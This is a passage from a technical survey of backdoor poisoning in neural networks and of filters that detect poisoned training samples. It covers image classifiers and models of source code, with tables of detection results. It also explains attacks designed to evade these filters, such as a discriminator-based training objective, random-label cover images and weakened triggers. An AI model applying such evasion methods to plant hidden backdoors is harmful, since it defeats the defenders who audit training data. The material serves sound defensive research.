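On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the two clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%, which again shows how much the trace depends on training.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also repeated Gu and colleagues' sticker attack on a classifier of cropped road signs. The backdoor failed at poisoned shares of 10% or less. At 15% and 33%, the clusters separated the stickered stop signs from the real speed-limit signs perfectly. *BadNets* had reported only average activations, so this is the first direct evidence that individual stickered signs form their own cluster.

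Because 2-means always returns two clusters, a defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues compared three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split near the middle, though some split 70/30. Classes with 15% poison split 85/15. The defender has to assume that poison is the minority.
- **Silhouette score.** Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. The ranges overlap, so no threshold is right every time.
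- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean samples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. This told clean and poisoned clusters apart in every test, but it costs an extra round of training.

Once the defender knows where the poisoned samples came from, they can correct the labels instead of deleting the samples. On the digits, further training on the corrected samples removed the backdoor in 14 passes through the data, while training from scratch took 80.

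Variation within a class didn't prevent detection here either. When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the clusters still separated clean from poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest this is because the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but not a 7 from an 8, since those shared a label. If so, the method works partly because the poisoned images are mislabeled. Clean-label poisoned images already belong to the target class, so only the trigger can distinguish them.

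### When two clusters are the wrong number

2-means minimises the average squared distance from each sample to its cluster centre. Separating the poison from the clean samples lowers this average by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, the same quantity that appears in the covariance formula. Splitting a clean Gaussian cluster in half along a direction with variance $s^2$ lowers it by about $0.64s^2$. In the worked example, where the poison contributes 5.7, splitting along any natural direction with a variance above 9 lowers the average more, and the two clusters then don't show which samples are poisoned. Independent component analysis rescales the directions to equal variance, which may be why it worked better than principal components for Chen, Carvalho and colleagues.

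In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) measured how well activation clustering works at different poisoned shares. On handwritten digits it worked well when 20% to 30% of the class was poisoned, but not below 10%. Above 50% it flagged the clean images, because they had become the smaller cluster. They could not find one cluster-size threshold that worked at every poisoned share.

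Their own filter infers the number of clusters from the data. It maps the latent vectors of each class to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. It then clusters the points by density with DBSCAN, which marks every point with at least 20 points within a fixed radius as a core point and joins core points within that radius of each other into clusters. A small clump can form its own cluster however large the rest of the class is. The filter treats the few points that belong to no cluster as poison.

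A varied clean class may also break into several clusters, so Guo and colleagues test how each cluster's features affect the network's decisions. They take the cluster's mean in the full latent space and subtract the mean of 100 trusted images of the same class. They add the difference to the latent vectors of trusted images from other classes and count how many the decision layer now assigns to the suspect class. If the cluster is clean, the difference is small and few decisions change. If it is poisoned, the difference contains the effect of the trigger, which should move many images into the suspect class.

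This test may be weaker with dirty labels, because the difference also contains features of the class the poison came from. In the invented stop-sign example, the difference is (4,4). Adding it moves an average stop sign from (5,1) to (9,5), where it is still a stop sign, so the test would miss the poison. In practice, Guo and colleagues' filter did well on CIFAR-10 even when all the poison came from a single class. On 16 kinds of German traffic sign, it flagged 96.5% of the poisoned images and 5.8% of the clean ones in the target class. It also worked on faces, which vary widely within a class, and with poisoned shares from 5% to 55%. None of these attacks was designed to keep poisoned and clean samples together in latent space, as the attacks in the next section are. The filter also requires trusted images of every class, unlike spectral signatures and activation clustering.

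### When the widest direction is the wrong one

SPECTRE, a poison filter from 2021, addresses a weakness in spectral signatures. The poison may add a lot of variance along $\Delta$ without making $\Delta$ the direction of greatest variance. Suppose the clean vectors have a variance of 25 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poison from the worked example lies along the second. The variances of the whole class are about 25 and 6.7, so the top component is the first direction. The poisoned vectors lie near the middle of that direction, so they get low scores. Spectral signatures therefore removes only clean images, which raises the poisoned share of the class.

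Whitening fixes this by multiplying the centred vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives vectors with covariance $\Sigma$ a variance of 1 in every direction. Whitening with the covariance of the clean vectors changes the variances from 25 and 6.7 to 1 and 6.7, so the top component now points in the direction of the poison.

However, the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and whitening with its covariance would turn both variances into 1 and erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case, with all the poisoned vectors at a single point, in which filtering fails both without whitening and with this ordinary whitening. Without whitening, filtering can only raise the poisoned share. Ordinary whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the top component is a random direction, which in a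 space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to the poison.

SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean covariance from the contaminated data. It computes the covariance of all the vectors and looks for a combination of directions in which they spread more than a Gaussian cloud with that covariance would. It drops the vectors that are most extreme in that combination, recomputes the covariance, and repeats until no such excess remains. Dropping a few clean vectors does little harm, because at this stage they are used only to estimate the covariance.

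Estimating the covariance requires far more samples than dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each latent vector had 4,096 coordinates, so the covariance matrix had over eight million distinct entries, but each class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the vectors to their top $k$ principal components. The poison direction may be lost if $k$ is too small, while too large a $k$ includes directions in which clean images are far from Gaussian. SPECTRE tries a range of values and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score after whitening. It also compares this score between classes to identify the target class, so it doesn't have to remove images from the other nine.

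The final score gives more weight to directions whose whitened variance is well above 1, so it can detect poison that spreads over several directions, which a single component would miss. An attacker can spread the poison this way by dividing the poisoned images between several triggers and showing all the triggers together when the detector is in use.

The SPECTRE paper compares the three filters on CIFAR-10 images of trucks labelled as deer. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned. Activation clustering had an unrealistic advantage because the test identified which of its clusters contained more poison. The last three columns give the number of poisoned images each filter removed.

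| Trigger | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels, one per image | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |

With 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 63% without a filter, 83% after spectral signatures, and zero after SPECTRE. The spectral signatures filter had removed only clean deer images, which is the failure that the theory describes.

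Spectral signatures performed much worse in these tests, even with 250 poisoned images, than in Tran and colleagues' own. Tran and colleagues used other class pairs and often larger triggers, and these choices evidently affect the outcome.

Ordinary whitening worked better in practice than in the worst case. Of 250 images with the periodic pattern, SPECTRE removed 2 without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with the robust estimate.

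SPECTRE also fails in some cases. When its designers tried other pairs of classes, it missed nearly all the poison in a few of the three-pixel attacks with 125 images. For dogs and cats, it removed only one poisoned image, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. The designers suspect that the network merges the clean and poisoned images in an earlier layer, in which case rescaling a later layer cannot separate them.

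### The usual settings on models of source code

Researchers chose the settings for all these filters mainly on small images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual settings for spectral signatures also suit models that read source code. These models write short descriptions of Python functions and are not detectors, but the poison works in the same way. The attacker renames variables or inserts code that never runs, then attaches a fixed, reassuring description to the altered function. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

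Le and colleagues combined three kinds of trigger with three poisoning rates and tried 28 filter settings on each combination. They varied the share of data removed, the model that supplied the latent vectors, and the number of singular vectors used for the score. Earlier work on code had settled on ten singular vectors instead of Tran and colleagues' one. Le and colleagues conclude that this usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases, although in their figures another setting gave a lower attack success rate in only five. Some differences were large. With randomly generated dead code as the trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, the usual setting left the success rate at 100%, while the best setting reduced it to 4.3%. With the same trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, no setting brought it below 99%.

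The best number of singular vectors depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, settings with ten or more left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for settings with three or fewer. This is consistent with SPECTRE's premise, since a weak signal is likely to lie below the top few components. The evidence is weak for Le and colleagues' recommendation to use few singular vectors at higher poisoning rates. At 5%, for instance, the averages were 76% with few and 82% with many, and the margins of error overlap. Defenders also rarely know the poisoning rate, and Le and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing the results.

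They also found that the share of poison a filter removes poorly predicts whether the backdoor survives. Its rank correlation with the filter's success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Both measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to compare filters, but defenders can't use them to check whether a real dataset is safe.

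A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters. At a 1% poisoning rate, the filter removed roughly 96% of the functions with randomly generated dead code, leaving about 0.04% of the remaining data poisoned. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time when the filter used ten singular vectors and 50% of the time when it used fifty. The success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that they come from very few test cases. But the result fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, so a filter can remove nearly all the poison from a large dataset and still leave enough for a backdoor.

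## Poison designed to leave no separate cluster

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all rely on latent separability, meaning that poisoned samples are separated from clean ones in latent space. Most of the attackers described so far did nothing to prevent this separation. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) tested an attacker who does.

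### Training a model to hide the difference

Their attacker runs the whole training process and so can choose the training objective. Alongside the classifier, the attacker trains a discriminator, a small second network that receives only the latent vector $H(x)$ and guesses whether the input carried the trigger. Let $B(x)$ be 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and let $\mathcal{L}_D$ be the discriminator's loss. The discriminator minimises $\mathcal{L}_D$, while the classifier minimises

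$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct classification, with the target class counting as correct for triggered inputs. The second rewards latent vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the invented stop-sign example, this objective would push the stickered signs from around (5,9) towards the ordinary speed-limit signs around (1,5). The sticker would have to suppress evidence of an octagon as well as add evidence of a speed-limit sign.

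Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of the training images and tested two network architectures on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. When they trained the networks in the ordinary way, the spectral signatures filter missed at most 2.4% of the poison. When they trained with the discriminator, the filter missed 47% to 69%, and networks retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates of 90% to 97%. On CIFAR-10, the filter discarded 46.5% of the target class but left 47% of the poison with one architecture and 63% with the other, which is about as much as the 53.5% that random deletion would have left. After activation clustering, the attack success rates were still 74% to 96%.

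However, the poisoned images themselves were ordinary, so a defender who trained a fresh network on the same data would have got the ordinary model, in which both filters worked almost perfectly. The experiment shows that a model can contain a backdoor without separable latent vectors, but not that an attacker can achieve this by changing the data alone.

### A trigger that works on one class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, studied the weaker attacker, who supplies some of the data but has no access to training. They first asked why ordinary poison separates so clearly. They put a trigger on 200 traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the GTSRB training set, and gave them the target label. The trained network assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target class, although only one class had carried the trigger in training. When they put the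 trigger on images that belonged to none of the classes, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class. The trigger evidently dominates the latent vector, regardless of the underlying image.

Their attack, TaCT, makes the network's output depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The attacker puts the trigger on images from one source class and gives them the target label, as before, but also adds the trigger to "cover" images from other classes, which keep their correct labels. A network that responded to the trigger alone would misclassify the cover images, so training pushes the network to combine the trigger with features of the source class. With 2% mislabelled images and 1% cover images, the attack success rate was 98.0% on the source class, while only 4.7% of triggered images from other classes were classified as the target class.

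Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its first two principal components and found the poisoned and clean images mixed together. Activation clustering could no longer distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones. At a setting that caught 95% of the target classes on GTSRB, it also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, compared with none under the ordinary attack.

### Testing for one group or two

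Tang and colleagues also designed a poison filter, SCAn, that finds TaCT. Where activation clustering examines each class by itself, SCAn uses what the classes have in common. It treats every latent vector as a sum,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is the variation within the class. In face recognition, the identity is whose face it is, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ has the same Gaussian distribution in every class, because a smile changes one person's face in much the same way as another's. The defender can then estimate the covariance of this variation, $S_\varepsilon$, from a small set of trusted images.

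For each class in the suspect data, SCAn then looks for the best division into two groups:

1. Assign each sample to one of two groups at random.
2. Estimate the identities of the two groups, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.
3. Compute $v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, the direction that best separates the groups relative to ordinary variation.
4. Reassign each sample according to which side of the midpoint it falls on along $v$.
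5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop changing.

The last step is a likelihood-ratio test of whether two groups describe the class better than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\Big],$$

where $j(r)$ is the group that contains $r$. If the two groups are the clean and the poisoned samples, this is approximately $n\,\pi(1-\pi)\,d^2$. Here $n$ is the size of the class, $\pi$ its poisoned share, and $d$ the distance between the two groups in units of ordinary variation. It is the covariance formula again, after rescaling.

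A large $J_t$ is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because splitting even a clean Gaussian class in half gives about $0.64n$. SCAn therefore compares the classes and flags any whose $J_t$ is far above the median. For poison to stand out, $\pi(1-\pi)d^2$ has to be well above 0.64. If 3% of a class is poisoned, $d$ must be greater than about 4.7.

SCAn detected 95% of TaCT's target classes on GTSRB while flagging only 0.15% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it flagged no clean classes at the same setting. TaCT's poison was therefore still separable from the clean images, although they appeared to merge when plotted along the two directions in which the class spreads most. SCAn still worked when the trusted images made up only 0.3% of the dataset and, in another test, when up to 17% of the trusted images were poisoned.

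Tang and colleagues also tried to defeat SCAn by adjusting the trigger. After 10,000 rounds of poisoning, retraining and adjustment, which took a month, they had not meaningfully reduced $J_t$.

### Random labels and weaker triggers

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, succeeded in leaving no separate cluster by changing the labels as well as the trigger. Their attacker controls only a small part of the data. As in TaCT, some triggered images keep their correct labels, but these come from all classes and are chosen at random. The rest get the target label.

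In the stop-sign example, an average stop sign lies at (5,1), so the sticker has to add more than 4 to the second coordinate to turn it into a speed-limit sign. If half the stickered stop signs are still labelled "stop sign", no single shift can fit them all. A shift of 8 misclassifies the half labelled "stop sign", and a shift of 2 misclassifies the half labelled "speed limit". To fit both, the network has to use details of the individual pictures together with the sticker, because the random labels follow no simple rule. TaCT's cover images do allow one, which is that the trigger changes the label only on the source class.

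Correct labels also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. If a half-strength sticker shifts a training image by 5 units, just enough to cross the boundary, a full-strength sticker might shift a test image by 10. This is consistent with Flynn and colleagues' finding that training with too strong a trigger can weaken an attack.

Finally, different training images carry different parts of the trigger, so their latent vectors can shift in different directions instead of gathering in one place. Qi and colleagues used these principles to build two attacks. Adaptive-Blend mixes pieces of a faint picture into the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses several small patches.

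### The results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with six older ones. Blend is the non-adaptive version of Adaptive-Blend, and the triggers in ISSBA and Dynamic differ from image to image. In every attack, 150 images carried both the trigger and the target label. In the dirty-label attacks, these images made up about 3% of the target class. The silhouette score here measures the true division into clean and poisoned samples, which a defender wouldn't know. The other figures are percentages, and every figure is an average of three runs.

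| Attack | Silhouette score | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by SCAn | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success without a filter | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 5.7 |
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.8 |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 1.0 |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 87.8 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 7.7 |
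| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 1.6 |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 76.5 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in the six older attacks and almost none in the two new ones. Activation clustering removed none of the poison in the new attacks. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's 92.0%. Adaptive-Blend was harder to detect than Blend, but its attack success rate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

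SCAn failed completely against Blend, probably because there were so few poisoned images. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number to 300, SCAn removed 94.7% of them. This fits the formula for $J_t$, because when the poisoned share doubles, the poison begins to stand out at a distance of about 3.5 instead of 4.7.

SPECTRE still removed 84% of Blend's poison when there were only 50 poisoned images, so the small number of poisoned images doesn't explain its failure. Both parts of the new design were necessary. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of Adaptive-Blend's poison. Without the weaker, varied triggers, it removed 28.0%, and the attack success rate was only 52.1% even before any poison was removed. When TaCT used the varied triggers of Adaptive-Patch, SPECTRE still removed 99.3% of its poison. This suggests that choosing labels at random matters more than including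 correctly labelled triggered images.

The attacker can also make the poison harder to detect by adding more correctly labelled images, but the attack then succeeds less often. When Adaptive-Blend used 200 of these images, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, and the attack's success rate was 74.1%. With 450, the success rate fell to 56.5%.

### Where the stealth runs out

The attacks stay hidden only while the poison is rare. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images to 1,000, the filters found many more of them. With that many examples, the trigger becomes a strong statistical pattern, and the network learns it despite the correctly labelled images.

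Even with 150 images, the poison had not merged completely with the clean samples. Knowing which samples were poisoned, Qi and colleagues fitted the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. The groups' distances from this boundary still differed, though much less than for the older attacks. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because in a 64-dimensional latent space like theirs, a boundary fitted to 150 poisoned points would show a gap of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation even if both groups had the same distribution. A defender without labelled examples of the poison can't fit this boundary.

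The results also depend on the network and the data. With VGG-16, a different image network, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of Adaptive-Blend's poison and 53.3% of Adaptive-Patch's. On GTSRB, it removed 43.0% and 74.4% respectively, but also discarded about a fifth of the clean images. SPECTRE removed none of the poison from either attack on GTSRB, but it also removed none from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT, so its failure there can't be attributed to the adaptive design.

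Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested the two attacks again with a different network. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of the data poisoned, they also found low silhouette scores, at 0.15 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.05 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.28 for Blend. But a second measure, which compares the latent distributions of clean and triggered inputs along the directions that best distinguish them, gave 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend and 2.08 for Blend, so by this measure the adaptive version was no better hidden than Blend.

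The two measures probably disagree because they use different images. Tajalli and colleagues computed the silhouette score from the poisoned training images, which carry weakened triggers, and the second measure from test images with the full trigger. An attacker who hides the poison in this way may therefore be easier to catch when the detector is in use. Qi and colleagues' own tests with STRIP partly support this. STRIP mixes an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It flagged 21.3% of Adaptive-Patch's poisoned training images when used as a poison filter, and 99.9% of the triggered test images, at a 10% false positive rate, when used to screen inputs. But it flagged only 7.4% of Adaptive-Blend's triggered test images. An attacker can also use a weaker trigger at test time. One such trigger reduced STRIP's detection of Adaptive-Patch to 35%, but also reduced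 the attack success rate to 59.7%.

Low separation can also mean that the attack has failed. At the same 0.3% poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 92.2% for Adaptive-Patch on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% on three other datasets. Its silhouette score of −0.05 on one of these, Imagenette, would suggest excellent stealth, but the attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Qi and colleagues had achieved 85.7% on Imagenette, but with more poison and more visible triggers. Adaptive-Blend was more reliable, with success rates between 54% and 88% on the four datasets.

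### Hard to find or hard to remove

A backdoor that leaves no cluster in the training data may still be easy to find or remove in the finished model. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested attacks designed to be stealthy in other respects and found that defences based on a model's parameters easily mitigated them.

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue that an attacker who can only poison data faces a trade-off, because adding poisoned samples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They detect backdoors by inspecting the model using a few trusted images. Their method repairs a copy of the model, then searches for a pattern that makes the original, but not the copy, assign images to one class. They scored the method by the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

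The evidence is fairly clear that backdoors are harder to detect when fewer images are poisoned. With a BadNets-style patch on five CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was 69% and the detection score was 0.56, barely above chance. With 20 images, the success rate was 99% and the detection score was 0.80. The number of poisoned images had less effect on removal. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired models by fine-tuning them on trusted images, equal to 1% of the training data, while pushing the latent space away from its old arrangement. Removing the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point with 10 poisoned images and by nearly two with 2,000.

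Lukas and Kerschbaum also tested Qi and colleagues' attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detection scores were 0.65 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.73 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.76 for BadNets. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the two attacks scored 0.95 and 1.00 respectively, so hiding the poisoned samples did little to hide the backdoor in the model. The repair method reduced both attacks' success rates to zero on CIFAR-10 and to 5% and 3% on ImageNet, where it needed 2.5% of the training data as trusted images. Each repair result comes from a single run. The attacks may also differ from the originals. With 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum's version of Adaptive-Blend had a 94% success rate, whereas Qi and colleagues had reported 18.1% with 50 mislabelled images.

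*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found instead that backdoors were harder to remove when there was less poison. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered and clean images were clearly separate in latent space, and retraining only the decision layer removed the backdoor. At 1%, the two were mixed together, and this repair failed. This is probably because a new decision layer can ignore the trigger only if the trigger has its own direction in latent space. Lukas and Kerschbaum's method also changes the feature extractor, so it doesn't depend on such a direction. Whether rare poison is easy to remove therefore depends on the method of repair.

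This constraint also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls training. Lukas and Kerschbaum built a backdoor of this kind by confining it to a small random subset of the model's weights. Its success rate after repair was at least 75%, with a detection score of no more than 0.66.

### A claim of a single cluster

Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, make the strongest claim against latent separability. They say that triggered and clean samples form a single cluster under their attack, with "optimal stealth in the latent space". The attack targets self-supervised learning, in which a provider trains a feature extractor on unlabelled images and customers add their own decision layers. The attacker is the provider and so controls training, as in Tan and Shokri's work, which means the result doesn't show what poisoned data alone can do.

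The training objective pulls the latent vector of each triggered image towards the average of a few reference images from the target class. Another term penalises differences between the clean and triggered distributions, including in their mean and variance. The attack success rate was between 93% and 99.7% on nine combinations of datasets.

The evidence for a single cluster is much weaker. Wang and colleagues show a plot of principal components. The same kind of evidence made TaCT's poison look merged, though SCAn could still separate it. They report no silhouette score and no results for SCAn or SPECTRE. They also trained a version without the term that aligns the distributions, but compared only its attack success, clean accuracy and image quality, so the comparison doesn't show whether that term merges the clusters.

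Their best evidence is a test with Beatrix, a method that flags inputs with unusual latent features. Its accuracy fell from about 97% against an older attack to just under 50%, roughly the level of guessing. On one dataset, STL-10, however, Beatrix flagged 22 of 502 clean images and only 4 of 497 triggered ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The triggered images seem to be more typical of the target class than its real members are, as expected if training pulls them all towards an average. A defender might find them by looking for samples that lie too close to the centre of their class.

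## Finding poisoned samples without relying on clusters

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch leave no clear cluster, partly because the weakened trigger changes images less than ordinary images of one class differ from each other. SCR, the filter that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to remove these ordinary differences first. For each suspect image, it uses trusted images of the same class to estimate the latent vector without a trigger, then examines what remains after subtracting that estimate.

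### Subtracting what trusted images can explain

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the latent vectors of the suspect images and of 30 trusted images per class. For a suspect image with latent vector $h_i$, SCR looks for the mixture of trusted vectors $h^r_j$ from the same class that comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|h_i-\sum_j \alpha_j h^r_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|^2,\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=1.$$

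The constraints keep the mixture inside the region that the trusted vectors span, and the $\lambda$ term penalizes mixtures that rely on only one or two of them. The residual $r_i = h_i-\sum_j\alpha_j h^r_j$ is the part of the latent vector that the mixture can't reproduce.

In the invented stop-sign example, suppose the four clean speed-limit signs at (0,5), (2,5), (1,4) and (1,6) are the trusted images, and $\lambda$ is zero. The stickered signs at (4,9), (6,9), (5,8) and (5,10) have residuals of (3,3), (4,4), (3,3) and (4,4), all in the same direction. A new clean sign that falls between the trusted ones has a residual of zero.

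Clean images leave residuals too, because 30 images can't cover all the variety in a class. SCR therefore looks for a residual that many images share. In each class, it fits two Gaussian clouds to the residuals, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift $u$. A class is suspicious if its shift is much larger than the median across classes. Within a suspicious class, SCR measures how far each residual extends along $u$ and flags the images that exceed a threshold calculated from the trusted images. SCR still searches for a second group of samples, but only after removing most of the ordinary variation.

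Yang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. When they replaced the mixture with the plain average of the trusted images, the true positive rate fell from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Scoring images by the length of the residual instead of its direction lowered the rate to 70.2% and 25.5%, respectively. Without the comparison between classes, SCR detected the poisoned images but also flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. The direction $u$ is fitted to the suspect images, so even the clean ones among them extend further along it than the trusted images do.

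### Nine filters on the same attacks

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other methods, using twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of those attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each cell below gives the average true positive rate and false positive rate, in per cent.

| Filter | What it looks for | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | A shared residual | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
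| SPECTRE | Outliers after whitening | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| SAM-Beatrix | Beatrix, on a network trained to respond more strongly to triggers | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of features | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
| Confusion training | Samples that survive disruptive training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| PSBD | Predictions that change little when neurons are switched off at random | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
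| AGPD | Unusual gradients | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| FLARE | Unusual activations across many layers | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
| SCAn | Classes that split into two groups | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 |

SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned images in all 30 tests. Every competing method detected less than 80% in at least one test on each dataset, even SPECTRE, which Yang and colleagues gave the target class and the number of poisoned images. Retraining without the images SCR flagged left the average attack success rate below 1% on all three datasets. SCR removed nothing from unpoisoned data.

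SCR's false positive rates are low overall, but the clean images it discards are concentrated in one class. On CIFAR-10, its false positive rate was 2.44%, or about 1,200 clean images, against BAAT, a clean-label attack that uses a natural attribute of the picture as its trigger. SCR flagged only the target class as suspicious, so it discarded more than a quarter of that class's 4,500 clean images. Across the twelve attacks, accuracy on the target class after retraining averaged 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images.

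The poison was also fairly common. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend had 500 mislabelled images, about 9% of the target class, and no attack in the comparison poisoned a smaller share. Qi and colleagues had used 150, about 3%, and found the attack easier to detect when they used more. This difference probably explains why SPECTRE caught 83.4% of Adaptive-Blend's poison here but only 6.9% in their experiments. SCR's 98.6% on the same attack therefore doesn't show how well it would work when poison is rare. It is harder to explain why SCAn failed to identify TaCT's target class on any of the three datasets, since Tang and colleagues designed it to catch TaCT and Qi and colleagues found that it did.

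The averages exclude attacks designed against SCR, which Yang and colleagues treat separately. An attacker who knows the method could try to give poisoned images residuals that point in different directions. They could also poison several classes so that no single class stands out, a case Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

Beatrix also uses trusted images, but it computes a Gram matrix for each image. The matrix contains the products of pairs of feature activations, which show which features are strong together. Beatrix flags images whose products fall outside the usual range for their class. An average stickered stop sign at (5,9) has a product of 45, while an average speed-limit sign at (1,5) has a product of 5. The method works if the trigger produces combinations that clean images don't, even when each activation looks normal by itself. Adaptive-Blend weakens this signal, and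 Beatrix caught 40.8% of its poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 13.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Features from another model

All these filters look for poison using a network trained partly on that poison. As Dey and Islam showed for flipped labels, an outside model that has never seen the suspect data can make poison much easier to find. One approach uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, to estimate the probability of each class for each image. It flags images whose given label is improbable or whose probabilities are spread over many classes (high entropy). Another estimates how densely the images of each class lie in the outside model's latent space and flags those in sparse regions. Both assume that poisoned images stand out in a model without the backdoor. Clean-label poison may not, because its labels are correct.

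Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, aim at clean-label poison by giving the filter a few examples of it. They train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100 and use it to compare suspect images from another dataset with 22 that an expert has verified, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between suspect image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for verified poison and 0 otherwise, the score is

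$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

This is a weighted vote in which $\tau$ sets how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes an image when its score reaches 0.5.

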